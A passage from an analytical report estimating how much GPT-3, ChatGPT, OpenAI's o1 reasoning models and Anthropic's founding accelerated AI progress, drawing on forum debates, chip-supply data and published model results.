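Falling prices would have helped Google and DeepMind less directly, since they could already afford the experiment. But Cottier estimates that a lab with the revised scaling laws and its own chips could train a GPT-3 equivalent for about $0.3 million, and a small team might have done that without having to persuade sceptical executives. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that the idea could have gone unused for many years.

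### The persistence fraction

A reasonable estimate is that GPT-3 arrived about six months early and that between a fifth and two-thirds of this gain lasted, in which case the leading models of 2025 would have arrived one to four months sooner because of GPT-3. If the initial gain was 18 months, the top of Cottier's range, the same fractions give roughly four to twelve months. The old trend line and the fall in costs support the lower part of the range, while the upper part is supported by the fact that later methods depended on GPT-3.

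If records showed that Google or DeepMind had approved a model of this size before May 2020, the estimate of the initial gain would fall, but the estimate of the fraction would change little. The fraction would be too low if GPT-3 had permanently increased the field's supply of money and chips. Hao's account contains little evidence of that in the first two years, when Meta's executives were refusing requests and Chinese technology companies treated large models as one more research project. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3's successors, is more likely to have had that effect, and it may have come sooner because GPT-3 did.

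## ChatGPT: whether a product launch enlarged the supply of money and chips

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was a modest advance on what OpenAI was already selling to software developers, but now anyone could talk to it in a web browser for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and couldn't recall any consumer internet product growing faster. Google and Microsoft were soon racing to build similar systems into their search engines.

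The ChatGPT launch mostly revealed a capability that already existed, so any lasting acceleration had to come from other people's reactions, such as investors spending more or chipmakers building more factories. In early 2023, people argued at length about how large that reaction was.

### The $10 billion

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, he published a defence of that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making AI more profitable. He argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that it did not yet matter much to anyone's profits because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

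Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In his view, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment. (He meant spending across the whole industry, not the $10 billion that Microsoft was reportedly putting into OpenAI at the time.)

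Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3, trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy to use. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He argued that they would have noticed sooner or later anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-4.

In February, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and it began berating users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. To Habryka, this suggested that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Their disagreement affects how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT, but not how much ChatGPT sped up AI progress.

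Asked to justify the $10 billion, Habryka worked down from the total:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, mostly inside large companies such as Google and Microsoft.
2. The total varies by about 50 per cent from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of the product-driven part, which seemed modest for the biggest AI product in years.

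Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He readily accepted an increase of $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion, because that is only 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole, including effects other than money, would bring it forward by one to four weeks.

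Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go to labs trying to build AGI, whereas most AI spending goes to ordinary applications, so each new dollar would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between the labs much fiercer, and for the extra investment attracting more investment.

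### From dollars to weeks

Neither of them showed how to convert a percentage into weeks, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. If spending doubles every year and a launch permanently raises it by a fraction s, spending reaches every later level ln(1+s)/ln(2) years earlier than it would have without the launch. The table below uses a multiplier of four, the middle of Habryka's range, for money aimed at AGI.

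| Extra spending | Total | Increase | Spending runs ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $500bn | 2% | 1.5 weeks |
| $10bn | $200bn | 5% | 3.7 weeks |
| $10bn, counted four times | $500bn | 8% | 5.8 weeks |
| $10bn, counted four times | $200bn | 20% | 14 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is roughly half the figures in the first two rows, as one would expect from someone who thinks money is about half of what sets the pace. Habryka's estimate is close to the figures in the last two rows. The two therefore agree about the $10 billion, and most of the difference between their answers comes from the multiplier.

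The multiplier is a guess that depends on an earlier guess. Habryka had previously supposed that a dollar spent on applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it, and he said he was hugely uncertain about that number. The multiplier also depends on what the total includes. One commenter thought $200 billion to $500 billion was far too high and suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. The commenter reasoned that if four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary and average pay of $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on it, when their entire workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000 people each at the time.

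If the total is $50 billion, $10 billion is a 20 per cent increase, which gives 14 weeks without any multiplier. But a smaller total presumably leaves out much of the loosely related spending that the multiplier was meant to discount, so applying both would make the same correction twice.

The growth rate also matters. If spending grows by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, a 5 per cent increase equals more than six weeks of growth. If the increase lasts for only one year, the field works at most 5 per cent faster that year and gains about 18 days, or about nine if half the extra effort duplicates other work. Some of that gain will also have faded by the time the field reaches the threshold, so Christiano's "less than a week" is reasonable.

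He later applied similar reasoning to his own work on RLHF and early language models. He guessed that it had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten. He also guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. Three-tenths of a per cent of three and a half years is about four days, so his estimate holds only if nearly all of the gain lasts. If it washed out as much as he expects other gains to, the figure would be closer to two days.

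### Money brought forward and money added

Christiano suggested it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If investors respond to the best AI they have seen, and GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised investment only for those 15 weeks. If spending was 5 per cent higher during that time, the field gained about five days of work.

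Habryka's side of the argument holds only if the launch started something that takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a company decides to build a data centre once it sees that the public wants chatbots, and that planning permission, a grid connection and construction take two and a half years. If it decides in January 2023 instead of late April, the data centre opens in July 2025 instead of October. GPT-4's arrival does not close that gap. If the company then waits to see how the first data centre performs before starting on the next, that one also opens 15 weeks earlier.

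Processes with their own schedules made gains wash out in the earlier cases, but such a process preserves a gain if the launch set its starting date. ChatGPT could not bring forward the H100, the chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023, because Nvidia had already announced it in March 2022. But according to Karen Hao, ChatGPT finally persuaded Google's leaders to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, which would mean the launch set the starting date for that project.

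Christiano said that he generally thinks fundamentals matter more and that Habryka sees events as more contingent. A commenter in a related debate went further than either, arguing that releasing a product some months early shortens timelines by *at least* that long, because investment, hiring and demand for chips build on one another. That would be a persistence fraction above 1, but as in the Conjecture exchange, compounding alone cannot produce this.

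### What companies spent

If the launch had a large effect on investment, company accounts should show it. The table shows capital spending by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft; Nvidia's sales to data centres in the quarter ending each July; and capital spending by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

| Year | Four companies' capital spending | Nvidia data-centre sales, quarter to July | TSMC's capital spending |
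|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $125bn | $2.4bn | $30bn |
| 2022 | about $150bn | $3.8bn | $36bn |
| 2023 | about $150bn | $10.3bn | $30bn |
| 2024 | about $240bn | $26.3bn | $30bn |
| 2025 | about $410bn | $41.1bn | $41bn |
| 2026 | about $725bn (planned) | $89.0bn | $52–56bn (planned) |

The four companies' totals for 2025 and 2026 come from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The earlier totals are approximate because companies account for leased equipment differently. Nvidia's latest figure comes from *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026).

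The four companies spent no more in the year after ChatGPT than in the year before. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic and Meta was reducing its spending, which hid a shift towards AI that is clear in Nvidia's sales. Those sales grew by about 48 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, then almost tripled in a year. On the old trend, they would have reached the July 2023 level in early 2025, about 19 months later, and the July 2026 level in about the autumn of 2030, so Nvidia is now about four years ahead of that trend.

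The gap between sales and the old trend more than doubled. It should have closed if ChatGPT had only moved spending forward by a few months and sales would otherwise have followed that trend. But the old trend doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. GPT-4 would still have existed, because OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT came out. AI image generators had already drawn investors' attention in the summer of 2022, and by that October newspapers were reporting that Microsoft was in talks to put more money into OpenAI. Later products, including programs that write software, gave companies further reasons to buy chips, and the sales figures combine the effects of all these developments.

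The timing of Nvidia's sales also does little to show whether ChatGPT increased demand for chips. Sales to data centres barely changed in the quarters ending in January and April 2023, then more than doubled in the quarter ending in July. That could be ChatGPT's effect after a delay for orders and manufacturing, or GPT-4's after a shorter delay. No companies had seen GPT-4 without having heard of ChatGPT, so there is no comparison group for separating the two effects.

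Dollar sales also exaggerate the growth in the number of chips, because prices can rise. Nvidia kept about 57 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the year to January 2023, and about 73 per cent the next year. Part of that increase arose because Nvidia had written off unsold stock in the earlier year, but it is also what one would expect when buyers compete for a limited supply.

### When money arrives faster than chips

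Suppose factories can make a million AI chips this quarter and sell them for $30,000 each, for a total of $30 billion. A product launch then leads one company to spend an extra $6 billion, while the others keep their budgets the same.

If the factories can't make any more chips, the price rises to $36,000 per chip, because $36 billion is now buying the same million chips. The extra $6 billion buys about 167,000 of them. Everyone else's $30 billion buys about 833,000, which is 167,000 fewer than before. This is pure replacement, since the company spending the extra money grows quickly while the world has as many chips as it would have had otherwise.

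With a supply elasticity above zero, some of the extra money produces extra chips. If the elasticity is ε and total spending rises by a factor m, the number of chips rises by a factor m^(ε/(1+ε)). For a 20 per cent increase in spending:

| Supply elasticity | Price | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20% | no change |
| 0.2 | +16% | +3% |
| 1 | +10% | +10% |
| 3 | +5% | +15% |

These elasticities are illustrative, but they show how much the earlier estimates depend on the supply of chips. At an elasticity of 0.2, only about a sixth of the extra spending turns into more chips. If the supply of chips doubles every year, a permanent 2 to 5 per cent rise in spending then puts it ahead by just two to four days, compared with one to three weeks at an elasticity of 3. Habryka's multiplier of three to five doesn't remove this constraint. A dollar aimed at AGI may well do more than an average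 dollar, but the field gains very little if that dollar is mostly spent outbidding another AGI lab for the same chip.

Money also buys things such as electricity and researchers' time, though their supply is hard to expand quickly too. Some of the buyers who are outbid will not be working on AGI. If a frontier lab outbids a company that wanted chips for recommending videos, AGI may come sooner even though the total number of chips is unchanged.

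Higher chip prices become profits for Nvidia and its suppliers, who may spend them on new factories, so supply responds much more to price over five years than over five months. Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) describes this response in stages. If labs bought all the available chips today, they could train bigger models next year. A second boost would require TSMC to make more chips, which is slower, and a third would require new factories, which is slower still.

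In the same post, he guesses that speeding up AI by a day through better *agents* (software that lets a language model carry out tasks in several steps) would slow later progress by about half a day, though he is sympathetic to anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day. In this report's terms, that is a persistence fraction of 0.5, with a range from 0.1 to 1. He then argues that the fraction must average exactly 1 across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings AGI forward by a day. If the fraction is below 1 for software, it must be above 1 for something else, and he thinks it is well above 1 for improvements in the quantity and quality of chips.

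He reasons that an area with little investment can easily expand later and catch up, whereas one that already absorbs huge sums cannot. If so, ChatGPT's effect depends heavily on where the money went. The gain might even grow if the money led to more chip factories, but there may have been hardly any gain to begin with if it bid up the price of existing chips.

Extra chips alone don't keep a field ahead for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new flagship chips account for most of the world's existing AI computing power within three years of their release. The H100s that companies competed to buy in 2023 are therefore a small part of what they have now. For the launch to have a lasting effect, it must have enlarged the industry's capacity to make chips.

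### Packaging, memory and power

An AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of fast memory, and advanced packaging, which joins them closely enough for data to move between them quickly. The finished chip then needs a building with enough electricity. An extra dollar spent on any of these adds little while another is in short supply, so the scarcest one largely determines the elasticity.

In 2023 the supply of AI chips was limited by packaging. TSMC had plenty of factories that could make the processors, since AI processors for servers accounted for only about 6 per cent of its revenue that summer. In September its chairman, Mark Liu, said that the shortage was of packaging capacity, not AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. But in October 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company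 had more than doubled its packaging capacity that year, would probably double it again the next, and still would not have enough.

Supply elasticity was therefore well above zero over a year or two, and packaging is the best candidate for what ChatGPT sped up. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity in response to orders, the expansion took time, and there was unmet demand for whatever it could add. If ChatGPT caused Nvidia to place its large orders 15 weeks early, some of that capacity probably became available as much as 15 weeks early too.

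There is much less sign of an effect on the factories that make the processors. TSMC's capital spending fell from $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023, and did not pass its 2022 level until 2025. In the meantime, AI companies could take over capacity that would otherwise have made chips for phones and computers, but this would replace other industries' chips rather than add to the total supply. In January 2026, when Wei announced plans to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, he said that a new factory takes two to three years to build. The spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029. He had also spent months asking cloud companies whether the demand was real. Because TSMC waited three years for convincing evidence, its investment probably depended little on whether the first sign of demand came in November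 2022 or March 2023.

Memory became the next obstacle. In May 2024 the South Korean company SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, said it had sold all of its 2024 production and nearly all of its 2025 production. In December 2025 its American competitor Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted, and expected shortages to continue beyond 2026. Micron announced the same month that it was giving up its Crucial brand of consumer memory to supply larger customers. According to Micron, AI memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so making more of it leaves less capacity for laptop and phone memory.

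Micron held the groundbreaking ceremony for a new factory in Idaho in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched. It expected the factory to produce its first wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are cut, in mid-2027. The launch can't have caused the decision to build the factory, though the demand that followed may have affected how fast Micron built it and what it will make there.

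The supply of electricity grows even more slowly in many places. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his biggest problem was no longer a shortage of chips, and that he might have chips in storage that he could not plug in. Companies that couldn't get a grid connection turned to gas turbines, which also ran short. The manufacturer GE Vernova said in December 2025 that it expected orders and reservations to reach about 80 gigawatts by the end of the year. It planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026 and 24 by 2028, so even at the higher rate the backlog would take more than three years to fill. A data-centre developer who now orders a turbine 15 weeks sooner takes an earlier place in the queue from another buyer.

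The writer Benjamin Todd, commenting on possible cuts to AI spending, points out that past investment has already determined much of the growth in computing power. If companies cut their spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have led them to raise it again. The same delay applies to an increase. The extra money of early 2023 could only slightly increase the number of chips that year, and by the time new capacity opened, investors had seen GPT-4 and several more generations of models.

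### How much of the head start was left

If ChatGPT brought the public's discovery of modern AI forward by 15 weeks, the time until GPT-4, the estimates in the 2023 dispute can be converted from weeks into persistence fractions. Christiano's one to four weeks becomes roughly 0.07 to 0.27, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks becomes roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Neither of them expressed his estimate as a fraction, and 15 weeks may be too short, because GPT-4 might have made much less of an impression if people had not already been used to ChatGPT. One participant in a related discussion thought Google and others were about six months from releasing something similar. With an initial gain of six months, the fractions become about 0.04 to 0.15 for Christiano and 0.3 to 0.6 for Habryka.

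The record of chip supply suggests that the answer depends on the capability threshold. Half of the 15 weeks might well have lasted for a capability that AI reached in 2024 or 2025, when packaging capacity was scarce and TSMC was adding it as fast as it could. Christiano's one to four weeks looks more plausible for a capability that depends on the processor and memory factories due to open in 2027 or later, because their owners either committed to them before ChatGPT or waited for years of further evidence.

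Internal records could change this. If TSMC or SK Hynix approved major new factories in the winter of 2022–23 because of ChatGPT, and would otherwise have waited much longer than 15 weeks, Habryka's estimate would be the better one even for the later threshold. If Nvidia had already placed its large packaging orders before December 2022, Christiano's estimate would be too high.

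## Reasoning models: a new training method matched within months

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a large technical advance, unlike ChatGPT. Other labs matched its test scores in a little over four months. The first models to match GPT-3 had taken a year or more.

OpenAI's o1, described in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), writes out a long *chain of thought* before it answers a question. Earlier models could do this when prompted, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the kind of reasoning that led to good results. o1 learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop approaches that weren't working.

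OpenAI's o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American school pupils, with one attempt at each. The company's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent. The score for o1 rose to 83 per cent when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was counted, and to 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On some language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o.

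o1's accuracy rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computation for reinforcement learning, and also each time it multiplied the computation for answering. Until then, labs had improved their models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They had spent comparatively little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending many times over before they ran short of chips. This was an overhang, and any lab with a good enough model could use it.

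### The models that followed

The scores below are the developers' own results on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per question.

| Date | Model | Developer | Score | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 45% | Test results and a few samples of reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 53% | The model's full reasoning, but no paper |
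| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50% | The parameters, but not the training method |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 74% | Little more about the method |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 73% (January update) | The model's reasoning, but not the training method |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 80% | The parameters and a detailed paper |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 78% | A detailed paper, but not the parameters |

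Seven percentage points is about one question on a 15-question exam, so the last four models are roughly level. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the fullest account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check.

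1. The model made 16 attempts at each problem.
2. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.
3. Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

The team trained R1-Zero without giving it worked examples or marking its reasoning. During 10,400 rounds of training, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team added several thousand readable examples and more training to produce R1.

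Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a different algorithm but made similar simplifications. It left out a component that estimates how promising each intermediate step is. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) explains that this component would have discouraged the model from taking wrong steps, when the researchers wanted it to learn to recover from them. Moonshot also left out the elaborate search through possible solutions that had worked for board games. The two companies published much the same simple method on the same day, which suggests that it was not hard to find once a team was willing to look.

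Matching the method was also cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000. The underlying model had cost about $5.6 million more, a figure that Bank of America analysts called misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But Cottier's $12 million figure for GPT-3 also covered only the final training run, and a company that already had a strong model did not have to pay for another.

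### Copying, parallel work or a piece of news

OpenAI took years to get this far. One of its researchers, Giambattista Parascandolo, recalled in a talk with the same title as the announcement that he joined in 2021 to work on reasoning and began by asking GPT-3 to think about a problem before answering. His colleague Noam Brown said in Sequoia Capital's podcast with the o1 research team that much of the research had failed, but OpenAI's leaders were willing to keep paying for it. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve models at mathematics, was unconvinced for a long time. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method beat all of the team's purpose-built systems, and he saw it stop, write that it had gone wrong, and reconsider its approach.

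OpenAI may have brought reasoning models forward by less than three years, because it spent some of that time on dead ends and the language models of 2021 may have been too weak for the method to work. To estimate the initial gain, we need to know what the followers were doing before September 2024.

In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1. In August, Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published research on improving a model's answers by using more computation when it answers. In January 2025 Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that reinforcement learning on chains of thought had become a new focus in 2024 for Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies. He was writing in hindsight and had a reason to make R1 look unsurprising. But DeepSeek's algorithm and the Google research were public before o1,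 so at least two of OpenAI's rivals already had important parts of the method.

For Moonshot, the news that OpenAI's method worked seems to have mattered more than any technical detail. Its Kimi Team cites OpenAI's announcement when introducing the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning, and writes that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, wrote after the release that one of the company's founders had found long chains of thought effective in small experiments more than a year earlier, but the company had not made them a priority, mainly because of the cost.

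In a forum debate about whether Anthropic should stop developing AI, one participant argued that everyone had been "absent-mindedly thinking" about the method behind o1 and running small experiments, but that other labs put vast resources into it only after OpenAI released a flashy demonstration. The participant believed that nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively, and guessed that AGI would arrive 5 to 10 years later if those three stopped. Another participant thought that even this understated how much depends on a few people, because breakthroughs often come from a small team whose direction was unpopular until it succeeded. If those few people had retired early, this participant argued, someone else might not have had the same idea a month later.

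The figure of 5 to 10 years assumes that all three labs stop for good, so it is not an estimate of o1's initial gain. Without o1, Google and Anthropic would still have been working, with large budgets and some interest in the method. The argument about tinkering is stronger than the figure. Google had been just as slow to commit to large language models before GPT-3.

The followers may also have copied. *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he did not go into detail. OpenAI made the same accusation to the Financial Times. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, instead credited DeepSeek with adding new ideas to published work, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*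 reported.

OpenAI had made o1 hard to copy directly by showing users only a summary of its reasoning, and it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for doing so. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages they used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny adding such text on purpose in the final phase of that training. Those answers may have helped, since they also think that worked reasoning on the web gave reinforcement learning something to build on. But the answers can explain the model's starting score of 15.6 per cent more easily than its rise to 77.9 per cent, which happened while the model was learning only from its own attempts.

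DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after o1-preview. That is very fast for a team starting from nothing, but feasible for one that already had the algorithm and a suitable model. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably did most of the technical work themselves, and o1's release led them to do it sooner and on a larger scale. Without o1, a comparable model from another lab would probably have appeared between three months and a year later. Evidence of a large reinforcement-learning run at Google or DeepSeek before September 2024 would support the lower end of that range. If those labs had run only small experiments by then, the delay might have been longer than a year.

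### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, before DeepSeek and Moonshot had matched o1. It reported an AIME score of 97 per cent for o3 under favourable settings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. The released models both scored about 92 per cent. OpenAI was three months ahead of Google in announcing its model but three weeks behind in releasing it. GPT-4, by comparison, had stayed ahead of other companies' models on most public tests for about a year.

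Amodei, quoted by BGR, said catching up was so easy because labs were on the early part of the scaling curve, where a little reinforcement learning brought large improvements. Several companies could therefore build a good reasoning model if they had a strong model to start from. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as everyone spent more. According to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, he also estimated that V3, the conventional model DeepSeek built R1 from, had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek was thus further behind in conventional training than in the new method.

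The expected separation is not obvious so far. In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, said in *2028* (2026) that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is vague, but it is not clearly more than the earlier gap of 7 to 10 months. Models that anyone can download have stayed close too. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

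DeepSeek probably helped more companies catch up than OpenAI did, because it published both its method and its model. Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) notes that some Chinese companies began building large models only after R1, and that many came close to the best open models within six months. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models and released them. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison, though not on programming contests.

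Anthropic thinks distillation without permission explains much of how China has stayed close. It accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and also points to smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped all this. Anthropic sells the models in question and is lobbying for tighter controls. It doesn't estimate how many months of catch-up come from distillation alone.

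Distillation mostly affects the lead, even if Anthropic is right about its scale. The threshold date changes only if the follower then makes its own advances, or if the leader works faster because it has less time before others catch up.

### A steeper slope for the whole field

Whatever happened to OpenAI's lead, progress across the field seems to have sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures:

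- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time;
- an index that combines several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

For each measure, the researchers took the scores up to a certain date and fitted eight curves to them. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added the next score and repeated the process. This is a tougher test than finding which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

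On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

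The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a program can check the answers, as DeepSeek's did. Progress in writing or legal judgement may not have accelerated nearly as much. The break is also less sharp than two straight lines suggest. For each measure alone, several smoothly steepening curves also forecast well, and the post on METR's trend mentioned earlier dates the faster pace to early 2024, before o1 came out.

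Even so, this is stronger evidence of a lasting change than there is for GPT-3, since training computation grew no faster after 2020. If reinforcement learning on chains of thought caused the change, the method has made the whole field progress faster for at least a year and a half. OpenAI's contribution is smaller, because it only made the method arrive sooner.

Suppose reasoning models improve twice as fast as the older kind, and that without o1 a rival would have released the first reasoning model six months later. How much of that six-month gain lasts depends on how good the rival's model would have been.

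- If it had started at o1's level, every later reasoning model would also have come six months later. The persistence fraction is 1.
- If ordinary language models had improved for another six months in the meantime, it would have started higher, by an amount that takes three months at the new pace. Later models would then have come three months late, a fraction of 0.5. If reasoning models improve three times as fast, the fraction is two-thirds.
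- If it had started at the level that reasoning models had actually reached by then, later models would have come on the same dates as they did. The fraction is 0.

The three cases differ only in what would have happened without o1, so Epoch AI would have found the same two lines in each. We therefore can't use the steeper slope to determine which case is right.

Google's record favours a low fraction. It released its first reasoning model three months after o1-preview and matched o3 three months after that, so its late start didn't hold it back for long. But Google could learn from OpenAI's example and, by the time it matched o3, from DeepSeek's paper as well. Without o1, it would have had to work out more for itself.

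Limits on computation are another reason to expect a low fraction for distant thresholds. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much computation as the rest of training, and a lab increases it tenfold every six months. After a year, the two are equal, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the lab's supply of chips. A lab that starts six months late reaches this limit a little more than six months late, and after that it can use as much computation as it could have with an earlier start. It is then behind only in experience and in its stock of training problems. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (February 2025) still placed the method early in its scaling curve, so a head start could matter for a while.

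For a capability that AI reached during 2025, half or more of o1's gain may well have lasted, which is about six weeks to six months on the range given above. For one that arrives in 2027 or later, a quarter or less seems more likely. More would last if reasoning models earned money early and labs used it to order chips much sooner than they otherwise would have.

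## Anthropic: whether an additional frontier lab speeds up the field

A new lab affects the field for longer than a single release such as GPT-3, ChatGPT or o1, because it keeps hiring, raising money and releasing models. The most disputed example is Anthropic, which researchers founded in 2021 after falling out with OpenAI's leaders. The founders said they would put safety first. Anthropic's Claude models now compete directly with OpenAI's, and in May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

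If Anthropic had never existed, most of its staff, its investors' money and its chips still would. OpenAI or Google would have ended up with many of these people and resources and used them for much the same work. Anthropic's effect on the speed of AI progress therefore depends mostly on how much of its work other labs would have done without it.

### The 2023 exchange

In June 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, a list of ways to avoid a catastrophe from AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. Its most controversial suggestion was to help a careful lab succeed. Such a lab could pay for safety research and develop practices for others to copy. Karnofsky (2023) thought the lab wouldn't have to speed up AI much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than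 other labs already had. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A commenter replied that staying at the frontier puts pressure on whoever is in front. Karnofsky thought this effect was small, because so many companies were competing that OpenAI would feel pressure with or without Anthropic. The commenter thought almost no other company was at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, since Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a plain GPT-4 that couldn't run code or connect to other services. Instead, it had to respond to a new version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once.

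The commenter guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had produced two significant features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) three to five months closer. The commenter attributed most of this effect to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought OpenAI had released early because of Anthropic.

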